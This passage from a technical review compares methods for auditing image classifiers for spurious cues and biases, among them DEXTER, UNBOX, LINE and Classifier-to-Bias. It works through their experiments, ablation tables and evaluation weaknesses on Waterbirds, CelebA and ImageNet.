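The first two rows differ somewhat from the results of Sagawa and colleagues because Kim and colleagues took the figures from another paper. DEXTER's words raised worst-group accuracy by about 28 percentage points on Waterbirds and 44 on CelebA. Kim and colleagues found their keywords in captions of misclassified photographs, whereas DEXTER found its words without any photographs from the dataset.

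Unlike the search for words, the third, fourth and fifth steps use the training images and their class labels. Someone with the classifier's weights but no training data could therefore find the words but not confirm them in this way.

The score is also a weak check on individual words. On CelebA, Kim and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 90.37% when they trained with the keyword "man" and 90.00% when they added the uninformative keyword "face". They count the small difference as an advantage, since a meaningless group behaves like a random sample and does little harm to group DRO. But it also means that "person" and "head" could be equally uninformative without lowering DEXTER's score.

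On CelebA, DEXTER's lead of 1.3 percentage points over the true labels is smaller than the variation between runs with true labels, which was about 1.5 points, so the higher score does not mean that DEXTER's words divide the images better. Several methods now come close to 90% on both datasets, so the test can separate useful words from useless ones but can hardly rank the useful ones.

The words also do not show how much the sea affects the classifier's output when a bird is present, a limitation that retraining does not reveal. The Waterbirds classifier has only two classes, so it must label a picture of an empty sea as either a waterbird or a landbird. DEXTER's result suggests only that it labels such a picture a waterbird.

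### Bias reports on faces

DEXTER can also turn its findings into a written report. Carnemolla and colleagues tested this on classifiers that sort FairFace photographs into ages 20 to 29 and ages 50 to 59. They trained one ResNet-18 on a balanced set and another on a set with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one, so that gender would help the second model predict age.

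For each class, DEXTER ran until it had 50 images that the classifier assigned to the class, up to a limit of 5,000 steps. GPT-4o mini wrote a one-sentence caption for each image. A second instance of the same model read the captions and wrote a report that had to end with a verdict on whether the class was biased.

| Classifier | Class | Gender in the report | Other attributes in the report | Verdict |
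|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with gender bias | 20–29 | a slight focus on men | skin tone, idealised facial features | possibly biased |
| Trained with gender bias | 50–59 | mostly women | light skin, youthful looks, serious expressions | biased |
| Balanced | 20–29 | varied | varied skin tone, hair and eyes | not biased |
| Balanced | 50–59 | not discussed as a bias | serious expressions | not biased, with reservations |

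The reports mention a gender imbalance only for the biased classifier, and the direction is correct both times. However, a reader who did not know about the experiment would have trouble identifying gender as the main problem. The first report mentions gender last, after skin tone and facial features, and in cautious terms.

The attention to skin tone may come partly from the instructions. Carnemolla and colleagues told the captioning model to describe the ethnicity and age features of any person in an image, but did not specifically ask for gender. The skin tones could reflect Stable Diffusion's tendency to generate certain skin tones, or the classifier could really depend on skin tone. FairFace has no planted link between skin tone and age, but a classifier trained on it could still have learned one, and the experiment did not test whether it had.

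The second report also attributes the youthful looks in the 50–59 images to social standards that link youth with attractiveness, which captions of generated images cannot establish. A simpler possibility is that the classifier had learned to treat women as older, so pictures of fairly young women were enough to raise the score. Giving the classifier photographs of men and women of the same age would test this.

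Crowd workers rated the reports on a scale from 1 to 5. Those on the biased classifier received 4.20 and 4.10, and those on the balanced one 3.89 and 3.88. But the raters learned from the question whether the training data contained a gender bias, and which gender was overrepresented, before judging whether the report identified this correctly. GPT-4, which gave similar ratings, was also told that the comparison was about gender. These ratings therefore measure how well a report fits a known answer. Testing whether the reports help people discover a bias would require asking uninformed readers to name it.

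Carnemolla and colleagues also generated reports from real training images, using the same captioning and reporting models, and compared them with DEXTER's. The two sets scored 0.90 on average for similarity in meaning. Some of this similarity arises because the same model wrote both sets to the same outline. Comparing the reports for the biased and balanced classifiers would have shown how high the score is when the findings differ.

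### Misleading starting words and added cues

BERT and Stable Diffusion have their own biases, which could affect the words that DEXTER returns. Carnemolla and colleagues tested the effect of a bad start by replacing the first pseudo-label with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and repeating the search for all 30 Salient ImageNet classes. On average, the classifier assigned 76.8% of the images to the right class, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary search.

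The search can evidently recover from a bad first word, but it did not always end at the same word. For "patio", an ordinary run went through "tree", "house" and "courtyard" to "patio", while the run with a misleading first word ended at "residence". The experiment also changed only the first word. If Stable Diffusion usually draws patios with expensive furniture, it does so throughout the search, regardless of where the search starts.

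Carnemolla and colleagues next tested whether the written reports contain invented details. For each of the 30 classes, a language model extracted visual cues from DEXTER's report. They added these cues to the prompt "a picture of a [class name]", generated 100 images, and compared the classifier's success rate with the rate for the class name alone.

The average rose from 64.73% to 81.06%, a gain of 16.33 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.43 to 25.24). Twenty classes improved, seven stayed at 100%, and three got worse. "Tank" fell by 1 point, "bubble" by 5 and "rifle" by 17. The cues for "rifle" included people in dark clothing. Carnemolla and colleagues regard only the rifle cue as a clear sign of an invented explanation.

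The individual prompts make the average harder to interpret:

| Class | Cues added to the class name | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel | young individuals and sharks | 41% | 94% |
| Puck | ice hockey gameplay and player confrontations | 0% | 79% |
| Space bar | grid layouts, framed artworks and black-and-white imagery | 6% | 57% |
| Miniskirt | women wearing miniskirts | 19% | 100% |

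The sharks could well point to a dependence on the sea, but the cue for "miniskirt" mostly repeats the class name, and the mention of ice hockey specifies which kind of puck to draw. A grid of framed artworks may look like the rows of keys on a keyboard, though the two have no obvious connection. Each cue raises the score, but it may do so by making the generator draw the object or something that looks like it.

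The test also did not compare DEXTER's cues with other plausible phrases. Adding "on an ice rink" to the prompt for a puck might help just as much without any search. The test used Stable Diffusion, the same generator DEXTER had used to find the cues, so it does not show that the cues would affect the classifier's scores for real photographs.

The same caution applies to comparisons between classifiers. Carnemolla and colleagues produced reports for AlexNet, two versions of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They found the class "jeep" to be biased for the ordinary ResNet-50 but not for the adversarially trained one, and "baseball player" to be biased for all four classifiers. They take the second result as a sign of bias in the shared training data, but it could also come from Stable Diffusion, which generated the images for every classifier.

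### How much the search needs gradients

DEXTER takes about ten minutes to find a prompt for one class on three H100 graphics processors, so all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about a week. DEXTER then generates 100 images from the prompt and writes the report in about 15 seconds.

The ablation suggests that the classifier's gradients may contribute little to this search. DEXTER chooses its pseudo-labels by comparing the classifier's scores, and the gradient that trains BERT to predict them never passes through the classifier. Carnemolla and colleagues did not report a run with the pseudo-label loss alone, so it is unclear how much of the 75.43% success rate depends on the classifier's gradients. Such a run would need only black-box access to the classifier, because BERT could learn which words to propose from the scores of the images they produce.

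## UNBOX: searching for prompts with output probabilities alone

UNBOX, a method by Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, needs only black-box access to the classifier. A language model rewrites the prompt for an image generator. After each attempt, the language model receives a short message about whether the probability of the chosen class rose or fell. Every candidate prompt is an ordinary phrase, so an auditor can follow the search as it runs.

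### From a probability to advice

Let p<sub>t</sub> be the prompt at step t, G the image generator, and φ(x)<sub>j</sub> the probability that the classifier gives to class j for image x. Each step has the following parts:

1. Generate one image, x<sub>t</sub> = G(p<sub>t</sub>).
2. Submit the image to the classifier and read the probability, s<sub>t</sub> = φ(x<sub>t</sub>)<sub>j</sub>.
3. *Trend:* compare s<sub>t</sub> with m<sub>t</sub>, a moving average of earlier probabilities. The trend is up if s<sub>t</sub> − m<sub>t</sub> > ε and down if s<sub>t</sub> − m<sub>t</sub> < −ε. Smaller differences count as no change. The tolerance ε is 0.0001.
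4. *Intensity:* compare s<sub>t</sub> with a threshold, which is 0.01 in the ImageNet experiments. The further the probability is below the threshold, the larger the change that the next prompt should make.
5. Look up the ready-made sentence for this trend and intensity.
6. A language model, the feedback agent, reads the prompt and the sentence and suggests changes.
7. The updater agent, which is the same language model with different instructions, makes these changes to the prompt.

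If S<sub>t</sub> is the sentence, A<sub>f</sub> and A<sub>u</sub> are the two agents, and M<sub>t</sub> is what the search has stored from earlier steps, the rule for the next prompt is

p<sub>t+1</sub> = A<sub>u</sub>(p<sub>t</sub>, A<sub>f</sub>(p<sub>t</sub>, S<sub>t</sub>, M<sub>t</sub>)).

For example, if the probability has risen but is still below 0.001, the sentence is an instruction to vary the subject and context strongly. If the probability has risen and is already fairly high, the instruction is to make very small adjustments in the same direction.

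The table shows five steps for the class "snorkel". The prompts and probabilities are invented, and the moving average covers up to three earlier steps. With 1,000 classes, a uniform guess would give each class a probability of 0.001.

| Step | Prompt | Probability | Moving average | Trend | Size of next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a picture of a random object | 0.0004 | none | none | small |
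| 1 | a red bicycle | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | down | strong |
| 2 | a swimmer in a pool | 0.0060 | 0.0003 | up | moderate |
| 3 | a swimmer in the sea | 0.0800 | 0.0022 | up | very small |
| 4 | a swimmer with a towel in the sea | 0.0300 | 0.0287 | up | very small |

In step 4 the probability falls by more than half but stays above the moving average, so the feedback agent receives a signal that the prompt has improved. The moving average keeps one unlucky image from misdirecting the search, but it can also hide a bad change to the prompt for a step or two. The towel may not have caused the drop, because each prompt gets only one image and different starting noise could have changed the score just as much.

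The language model, gpt-oss-120b, handles only text, so neither agent receives the image. If the generator leaves out the towel mentioned in the prompt, the agents will still interpret the score as if the towel were in the image.

The message for the first step specifies a single, centred subject on a plain background with even lighting. This makes early scores easier to compare, but it also steers the search away from backgrounds, which a biased classifier may depend on. Later messages include suggestions to change the context.

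### Two memories

The first memory stores every prompt from the whole search that reaches a probability of at least 0.01, which is ten times chance level. UNBOX then splits these prompts into words, drops words such as "the" and "with", generates an image from each remaining word alone, and records the classifier's probability. It returns the five words with the highest probabilities as its descriptors.

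In the invented example, the prompts from steps 3 and 4 qualify. If "sea" alone scored 0.05, "swimmer" 0.02 and "towel" 0.0003, the list would correct the misleading praise for the towel. The list also keeps several cues for one class, while a search that follows a single prompt could end with only one. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues give the example of "dog sled", where huskies, snow, a sled or people in winter clothes may each raise the score.

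Scoring the words separately makes the result easier to interpret than a long prompt, in which any word could be responsible for the score. But each word is scored on only one image, so a poor word can make the list by chance. Separate scoring can also split two-word names. The test classes include "space bar" and "seat belt", and "bar" alone may well produce a picture of a pub.

The second memory holds the last ten prompts and the feedback agent's comments on them. It helps the agents avoid returning to a prompt they have just rejected, and shows which recent changes have helped.

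### Feedback in words

The idea of optimising through written feedback comes from *TextGrad* (2024), a software framework for systems in which language models pass text to one another. Ordinary gradients cannot pass through such a system because its parts exchange sentences instead of numbers. The framework records how each text depends on earlier ones and works backwards from the output, as backpropagation does in a neural network. At each stage, a language model comments on how the earlier text should change to improve the later one. These comments are called "textual gradients", and *TextualVerifier* (2025) describes them as critiques and suggestions.

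The comparison with gradients is loose because UNBOX's message contains only one trend and one intensity for the whole prompt. The language model has to guess which word caused the change.

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether textual feedback behaves like a gradient. They optimised a language model's instructions for three sets of questions, covering science, logic and arithmetic. In some runs, they gave the optimiser wrong answers as if they were correct, which should have pushed the instructions in the wrong direction. Accuracy did not fall significantly on any set. They think such optimisation mostly improves general advice, such as reasoning step by step, and rarely draws on any one question. Their main comparisons, with 30 runs per setting, had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect,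 so they could have missed smaller ones.

Their explanation does not carry over directly to UNBOX, because a prompt for an image generator has no answer format or reasoning style to improve. The result still raises the question of how much the trend messages matter. Selection could produce much of the improvement, as it does in a genetic algorithm, with the language model supplying varied guesses and the first memory keeping the successful ones. Running UNBOX with randomly shuffled trend messages would test this, but the UNBOX experiments do not include such a run, and even the most reduced version of the method kept the messages.

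### Running the search

Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues studied an ordinary ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, using the 30 ImageNet classes from the DEXTER experiments. FLUX.1-schnell, a fast text-to-image model, generated each image in a single denoising step.

A search ends when the classifier assigns ten images in a row to the target class, or after 1,000 steps. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two H100 graphics processors, one for the images and one for the language model, so a single class can take up to about four hours and ten minutes. All 1,000 ImageNet classes could take up to 174 days on this equipment, compared with about a week for DEXTER on three H100s.

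A full UNBOX search submits 1,000 images to the classifier, plus one for each word that it tries alone, while XDream's evolutionary search used 10,000 images per unit. An auditor who pays for each query may prefer UNBOX even though each of its steps takes longer.

The stopping rule also affects what the search finds. If pictures of the sea are enough to produce the label "snorkel", the search can stop before it has generated a clear picture of a snorkel. The auditor then learns one way to obtain the label but may miss others.

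### Comparison with methods that have more access

The main experiment compares UNBOX with DEXTER and two methods that label units with words from a fixed list, CLIP-Dissect and WWW. CLIP-Dissect runs a collection of photographs through the network and records how strongly each one activates a unit. It then uses CLIP to find the word that best matches the photographs with strong activations. WWW also needs photographs and a word list, which contains about 80,000 words, compared with about 20,000 for CLIP-Dissect.

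To get five words per class from these two methods, Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues took the labels of four units in the layer before the class scores and added the label of the class output. They then evaluated all the methods in three ways:

- *Class name:* how similar the five words are in meaning to the name of the class, according to a language model's text vectors.
- *Training photographs:* how similar they are to the most frequent keywords in LLaVA's captions of 100 training photographs of the class.
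- *Validation photographs:* how well they match ImageNet's validation images of the class.

| Method | Needs | Class name: ResNet-50 | Class name: ViT | Training photographs: ResNet-50 | Training photographs: ViT | Validation photographs: ResNet-50 | Validation photographs: ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WWW | weights, photographs | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| CLIP-Dissect | weights, photographs | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
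| DEXTER | weights | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| UNBOX | probabilities | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Random words | nothing | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

For comparison, the true class names score 0.90 on the validation photographs, and the keywords from the training captions score 0.76.

CLIP-Dissect does best on ResNet-50 by all three measures. On the transformer, UNBOX leads on the first two, but WWW is well ahead on the third, which uses the validation photographs. UNBOX's advantage over WWW for class names on ResNet-50 is small given that UNBOX's score had a standard deviation of 0.09 over three runs. The third measure also gives WWW and CLIP-Dissect an advantage, because both had already used the validation photographs to choose their words.

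These results are still impressive for a method that starts from "a picture of a random object" and receives only probabilities. But using ImageNet may have helped, because its list of classes has been public for years and was probably in the language model's training text. A company's private categories would be harder to guess.

UNBOX scores higher than DEXTER throughout, but this does not show that probabilities are a better guide than gradients, because UNBOX also uses much newer models. DEXTER chooses words with BERT and generates images from them with Stable Diffusion 1.4. It uses older models partly because its gradients must pass through the generator, which takes a lot of memory. Without gradients, researchers can easily substitute a newer generator. A fair test of the two search methods would use the same generator for both.

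### CLIP-Dissect on transformers

Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues suggest that methods based on internal activations may not transfer well to different architectures. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) also found that CLIP-Dissect did worse on a transformer. They generated images from each label and measured how often these activated the labelled unit more than a random photograph did. Images generated from CLIP-Dissect's labels did so 87% of the time on ResNet-50 and 74% on ViT-B/16, compared with 50% expected by chance.

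But their own method, LINE, also uses internal activations, and it scored 97% and 94% on the same test. Transformers' units can therefore be labelled successfully by this measure, and some of CLIP-Dissect's difficulty must come from how it chooses words. The four internal units may also respond to features that many classes share. An accurate label for such a unit would not closely match the name of any one class, so it would get a lower similarity score despite being correct.

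An auditor with black-box access could run a simpler version of CLIP-Dissect. Finding the units that matter most for a class requires the model's weights, but labelling the class output itself requires only that output's scores for a collection of photographs. UNBOX has the advantage of needing no photographs. The published comparison does not show how well the class-output label works on its own.

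### Does low similarity indicate bias?

Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues argue that a low similarity to the class name may reflect a bias in the classifier instead of a failure of the method. If a classifier assigns pictures of people typing to "space bar", "typing" accurately describes what it responds to, although it differs from the class name.

This is a reasonable interpretation for a class whose bias someone has confirmed separately, but it undermines the use of similarity as a measure of success. UNBOX treats its score of 0.49 on the transformer as better than DEXTER's 0.34, yet by the same argument DEXTER might have found more biases. No score can count against the method if high scores are interpreted as success and low scores as discoveries.

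The existing data could help separate the two explanations. If low similarity comes from bias, it should be concentrated in the fifteen classes with only spurious features. The DEXTER experiments give some reason to expect this, because the class name alone was a much weaker prompt for these classes. But the similarity scores for UNBOX are averages over all 30 classes, so they do not show whether the two groups differ.

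From ResNet-50 to the transformer, the similarity of UNBOX's descriptors to class names falls from 0.64 to 0.49, and their similarity to captions of training photographs falls by a similar amount, from 0.63 to 0.45. This looks more like a less successful search than a shift towards describing context. If the descriptors had shifted towards context, their similarity to the captions should have fallen less, because captions of snorkel photographs, for example, probably mention water even if "water" is far from the class name. However, the transformer could also depend on cues that captions rarely mention.

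A more direct test would be to generate many images from the descriptors and many from the class name, then compare the probabilities the classifier assigns to the class. If the descriptors' images score higher, the classifier responds to what the descriptors describe, regardless of how similar they are to the class name. If the images score much lower, the search has missed something the classifier responds to. An auditor who knows the class name needs only black-box access to run this test.

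### What each component contributes

To measure the effect of UNBOX's components, Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues ran reduced versions on ten classes.

| Memory of best results | Intensity | Class name | Training photographs | Validation photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| no | yes | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| yes | yes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Adding intensity doubled the similarity to the training captions but hardly affected the other two measures. Adding the memory of the best results improved all three substantially.

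The experiment does not include a version with this memory but without intensity, so intensity may add nothing once the memory is in place. The memory also both guides the agents during the search and supplies the five words at the end, so removing it changes two things at once. One could separate these effects by hiding the stored words from the agents but still using them as the final answer. That version might do almost as well, in which case the main benefit would come from scoring words individually, not from a better-guided search.

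The ten classes also seem easier than average. The full method scored 0.90 for class names on them, but only 0.64 on ResNet-50 over all 30 classes. If the ten are part of the same ResNet-50 results, the other twenty classes average about 0.51. The memory might help less with those.

### Finding slices in Waterbirds and CelebA

For Waterbirds and CelebA, Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues changed the procedure in three ways. They began with a hint about the domain, "a picture of a bird" or "a picture of a celebrity". They raised the thresholds from 0.01 to 0.9, which makes sense because even an uninformative image can get a probability of 0.5 from a two-class classifier. They also added an image captioner, LLaVA, which listed five visual details in each image that reached a high probability. The most frequent details over the whole search became the descriptors. On Waterbirds, these included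 "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

With the hint, the search uses slightly more than the output probabilities. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues defend this by arguing that an auditor usually knows what a classifier is for, even without the exact list of classes. The hint also helps with finding biases, because a search that starts with a bird is more likely to keep one in the picture, so changes in the score may depend more on the setting.

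The captioner's words get less testing than the words in the ImageNet experiments. UNBOX ranks them only by how often they appear and does not score them individually. A generator may often put birds on branches whether or not a branch affects the score. Comparing how often "branch" appears for high-scoring and low-scoring images from the same search would check this with little extra work, since the search produces both.

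The researchers then retrained the classifiers with UNBOX's words, in the same way as for DEXTER. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% on Waterbirds and 90.01% on CelebA. Both figures are far higher than with ordinary training, but lower than with DEXTER's words, by about two percentage points on Waterbirds and one on CelebA. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy matched that of training with the true group labels, but average accuracy was lower, at 90.9% instead of 93.3%.

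### Biases in ImageNet classifiers

The ImageNet searches also produced examples of possible biases. The table's last column gives the type of features each class has in Salient ImageNet, according to the list that Carnemolla and colleagues used for DEXTER.

| Class | Classifier | What raised the probability | Features in Salient ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel | ResNet-50 | water, waves and marine animals | spurious |
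| Baseball player | ResNet-50 | outdoor sports in general | spurious |
| Daisy | ResNet-50 | vegetation in the background | core |
| Space bar | ViT | typing, whether or not the key is visible | spurious |
| Horizontal bar | ViT | straight lines, such as the edge of another object | spurious |
| Library | ViT | classrooms and notice boards | core |

Four of the six examples agree with Salient ImageNet, but the researchers selected the examples, so this is not a success rate. The two disagreements may not be errors, since Salient ImageNet's labels describe a different network.

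The result for "snorkel" is the most convincing, because DEXTER's report on the adversarially trained network had already mentioned sharks, and UNBOX found marine animals and water using a different classifier, generator and search. The "space bar" result also has some support, because ImageNet has a separate class for computer keyboards, which the transformer could have chosen as a better label for a picture of someone typing.

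"Library" is harder to interpret. ImageNet has no class for classrooms, and the classifier has to divide its probability among the 1,000 classes it has. "Library" may be the closest option for a room with desks and notice boards. To find out whether this is a harmful bias, an auditor would need to check how the classifier handles real libraries that do not resemble classrooms.

Some of these interpretations also use more than black-box access. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues examined the images with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to make a heatmap of the regions that contributed to a class score. For "horizontal bar", the heatmap often highlighted the edge of an unrelated object. An auditor with only output probabilities could see the same images but might not notice these edges without the heatmaps.

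The images also don't show what happens when a cue is missing. *OCCAM* (2026), a later black-box method, identifies concepts in an image, removes them one at a time and measures how the class scores change. It combines the results from many images to map which concepts each class depends on. An auditor could use UNBOX to propose "water" as a cue, then use a removal test like this to measure how much the score falls without it.

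Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to run a similar check on internal units. Removing a volcano or a steam train from a photograph reduced the corresponding unit's activation almost to zero. In other cases, the editing model left part of the object in place or altered something else. An auditor would therefore have to inspect the edited images before trusting the scores.

### A related search with averaged scores

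LINE is the method most similar to UNBOX. It labels individual units, so it needs their activations, but it doesn't use weights or gradients. It starts with the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and finds the five whose photographs activate the unit most. It adds five random names to form a scoreboard. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then uses the scoreboard to propose a new concept, for example "red fruit" after high scores for "strawberry" and "cherry". An image generator produces five images of the concept with varied angles and lighting, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one last concept that summarises the top three, and LINE returns the highest-scoring concept overall.

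UNBOX gives the language model the latest probability as a sentence, while LINE gives it the numerical scores of all the concepts so far. LINE also averages over five images, so one unusually high-scoring image affects it less. It needs only about 105 generated images per unit, including those for the ten starting concepts, but this efficiency depends on starting with photographs and class names, which UNBOX doesn't have. On average, LINE's final label was one of the original class names for three quarters of the units. When Zaigrajew and colleagues kept only a tenth of these names, success on the test with generated images fell by at most six percentage points, and the language model supplied up to 58% of the final labels.

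Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured how well a label predicts a unit's response to ordinary photographs. They had a second vision-language model rate how closely each photograph matched the label, then correlated these ratings with the unit's activations. For LINE, the correlation averaged only 0.08 on ResNet-50 and 0.03 on ViT-B/16. A fair label can have a low correlation because most photographs do not show the concept, but the contrast with the 97% and 94% success rates on generated images is large. A concept that reliably produces strong activations may explain little of a unit's behaviour on other images, as the theorem of Geirhos and colleagues would suggest.

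### Cues that are hard to name

UNBOX can find only cues that a prompt can express. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues report that it failed on the class "howler monkey". Many ImageNet photographs of howler monkeys have dense foliage in the background, and the researchers think the classifier depends on subtle combinations of texture and shape in the leaves. Rewording the prompt then barely affects the probability, and the search goes back and forth without settling.

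This may be only part of the explanation, because the class has a simple name. If "howler monkey" is a good prompt, trying it should eventually help the search, whatever the leaves look like. Either the language model never proposed a prompt close enough to the name to raise the probability, or the generated images of howler monkeys lacked something the classifier needs. Submitting a few images generated from the class name would show which.

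LINE shows the same limit for individual units. The table compares its labels with DEXTER's words for five units of the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

| Class linked to the unit | DEXTER | LINE |
|---|---|---|
| Daisy | daisy | daisy |
| Jeep | tractor | tractor |
| Rifle | rifle | grand piano |
| Patio | window | iPod |
| Bathing cap | population | graduation attire |

The methods agree on the first two units. For the others, the words may describe different aspects of a shape or texture that has no common name, or at least one description may be wrong. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the unit labelled "graduation attire" as hard to put into words. They also blame the ImageNet class names that the search started from, none of which had much to do with the feature. DiffExplainer's soft prompts avoid this limit but give an auditor no phrase to test.

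UNBOX may also work poorly on specialised images, because it relies on a language model and a general-purpose image generator. The language model may not know the terms for a faint pattern in a medical scan, and the generator may not draw the pattern correctly even from the right term. Zaigrajew and colleagues, whose method uses the same two kinds of model, list medical and satellite images among the areas where it may not work for this reason.

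The failure on "howler monkey" was visible because the search did not settle. A failure would be easier to miss if the classifier depended on both water and a particular texture. The search could reach a high probability with "water" and stop, without revealing that the texture also mattered.

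## Classifier-to-Bias: proposing biases and testing them on retrieved photographs

UNBOX and the methods before it look for inputs with high scores, so they can stop at the first cue that produces one. In *Classifier-to-Bias* (C2B), Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) instead ask a language model which biases a classifier might have, collect ordinary photographs that show each one, and measure the classifier's accuracy on them. C2B is meant for someone who has downloaded a classifier from the internet and has no labelled images to test it on. They only need to supply a task description and a list of classes.

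### From a task description to a bias score

C2B describes a possible bias by an attribute, such as the setting, and the values it can take, such as "in a garden" or "near a door". It goes through these steps for each class:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the task description and the class name, then lists attributes and their values. For an ImageNet class, it proposes about ten attributes with 29 values in total.
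2. The language model writes a caption for each value, for example "A photo of a birdhouse in a garden".
3. A retrieval system finds 20 photographs for each caption. One version uses CLIP to search CC12M, a collection of 12 million images from the web, and another uses the search engine Bing.
4. The classifier labels the photographs. C2B treats the caption as the truth, so every photograph found with the caption above counts as a birdhouse in a garden.
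5. C2B compares the classifier's accuracy across the values of each attribute.

Let A<sub>j</sub> be the accuracy on photographs with value j, and let n be the number of values. The bias score is the accuracy for one value minus the mean accuracy for the others:

φ<sub>j</sub> = A<sub>j</sub> − (1 / (n − 1)) Σ<sub>k≠j</sub> A<sub>k</sub>.

Here is the calculation for a birdhouse in three settings, with invented accuracies:

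| Setting | Accuracy | Mean of the other two | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a garden | 0.90 | 0.65 | +0.25 |
| Near a door | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| Near a window | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

A positive score means the classifier does better with that value. The scores for one attribute add up to zero because they measure only differences. A classifier with accuracies of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 would get the same three scores, so an auditor should also look at the accuracies.

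Guimard and colleagues count a bias as present if the score is at least 0.05 from zero. This is a low threshold for 20 photographs, since one photograph changes the accuracy by 0.05. If the classifier's true accuracy were 80% in all three settings, a given score would still meet the threshold by chance roughly 70% of the time. An auditor could reduce this problem by retrieving more photographs for the values with the largest scores.

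Classifier-to-Bias needs less access to the classifier than UNBOX does, because it can calculate accuracy from the predicted label alone. It submits about 570 photographs for each ImageNet class, and an auditor can reuse them for any other classifier with the same classes.

Using real photographs also avoids patterns introduced by an image generator, such as always placing birdhouses in gardens. C2B averages scores over ordinary images, so it does not need to infer those scores from an extreme image, which Geirhos and colleagues proved to be unreliable. But photographs of birdhouses near windows may differ from those in gardens in many other ways, such as lighting or the size of the birdhouse, and we cannot tell from the score which difference matters.

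In the experiments, a vision transformer recognised rectangular birdhouses better than spherical ones, and a ResNet-50 recognised minibuses better by day than at night. A classifier of facial attributes detected high cheekbones better on smiling people than on angry ones. This last result may not be a bias in the sense used here, because smiling raises the cheeks and could make high cheekbones easier to see.

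### Bias-to-Text: starting from the errors

The main alternative to C2B is Bias-to-Text, by Kim and colleagues. Its retraining procedure was also used in the DEXTER and UNBOX experiments. Bias-to-Text starts from the classifier's errors, so it needs photographs with correct labels. For each class, a captioning model describes the misclassified photographs, and a keyword extractor picks out the common words.

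Some of these words have nothing to do with the errors. Captions of misclassified waterbirds will often contain "bird", but so will captions of correctly classified ones. Kim and colleagues therefore give each keyword a a score,

s(a) = sim(a, misclassified images) − sim(a, correctly classified images),

where sim is the average cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the word and its vectors for the images. For the waterbird class, "bamboo" scored 2.85 on their scale and "bird" scored −0.09. Across the keywords for this class, higher scores went with lower accuracy on the images that matched the keyword, with a correlation of −0.95.

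A keyword describes what appears in the misclassified images, which is often the opposite of what the classifier relies on. In CelebA, for example, the keyword for the class "blond" was "man", because the classifier associates blond hair with women.

Kim and colleagues also looked for unknown biases. On Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from countries with different income levels, an ImageNet classifier often failed on objects from poorer countries, and the keywords suggested why. They included "cave" for wardrobes, which often stood in dark places, "fire" for stoves, and "hole" for toilet seats, probably because the classifier was unfamiliar with squat toilets. On ImageNet, a classifier built from CLIP tended to mistake horizontal bars in playgrounds for swings, and stethoscopes for dummies when the photograph included a baby.

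A keyword can result from mislabelled data rather than a fault in the classifier. "Bee" appeared as a keyword for the class "fly" because some ImageNet photographs labelled as flies show bees.

Retraining provides some evidence that the keywords reflect the classifier's behaviour. After training with group DRO, "man" was no longer a keyword for "blond", and the score of "seagull" for the landbird class fell from 3.10 to 1.85. All five captioning models tested produced the keywords for the main biases, "man", "forest" and "beach", but only one produced "lake". Kim and colleagues warn that captions may be less informative for medical or satellite images.

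### Comparison on CelebA and ImageNet-X

Guimard and colleagues compared C2B with Bias-to-Text on five classifiers. For CelebA they used FaceXFormer, a model that recognises facial attributes. For ImageNet they used three sizes of ResNet and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They gave Bias-to-Text the labelled validation images of both datasets, but gave C2B only the task descriptions.

The first evaluation uses existing annotations. When the task is to recognise one of CelebA's 40 attributes, the other 39 serve as possible biases. ImageNet-X supplies 16 factors for ImageNet's validation images, including pose, background and colour. An attribute counts as a bias if the classifier's accuracy for a class differs by more than 0.05 between images with and without it.

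The methods return free text, so the evaluation uses a language model's text vectors to match their wording to the annotations. A hit is an annotated bias that the method finds with the same direction. A false hit is one it finds with the opposite direction, such as reporting that smiling helps when it hurts. All other annotated biases count as misses.

The second evaluation covers proposed biases without annotations. LLaVA answers questions about each validation image, such as whether the lighting is bright or dim, and Guimard and colleagues recalculate the bias scores from its answers. Each proposed bias gets 1 if the two results agree, −1 if they point in opposite directions, and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table shows the average.

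| Classifier | Method | Hits | False hits | Misses | Agreement with LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceXFormer | Bias-to-Text | 4.5% | 3.1% | 92.3% | 0.10 |
| FaceXFormer | C2B, Bing | 12.3% | 6.9% | 80.8% | 0.22 |
| FaceXFormer | C2B, CC12M | 10.8% | 7.8% | 81.5% | 0.25 |
| ResNet-50 | Bias-to-Text | 2.4% | 2.2% | 95.4% | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50 | C2B, Bing | 7.8% | 8.5% | 83.7% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | C2B, CC12M | 11.2% | 11.3% | 77.5% | 0.20 |
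| ViT-B/16 | Bias-to-Text | 2.1% | 2.0% | 95.9% | 0.20 |
| ViT-B/16 | C2B, Bing | 7.7% | 7.2% | 85.1% | 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16 | C2B, CC12M | 10.9% | 11.1% | 78.1% | 0.21 |

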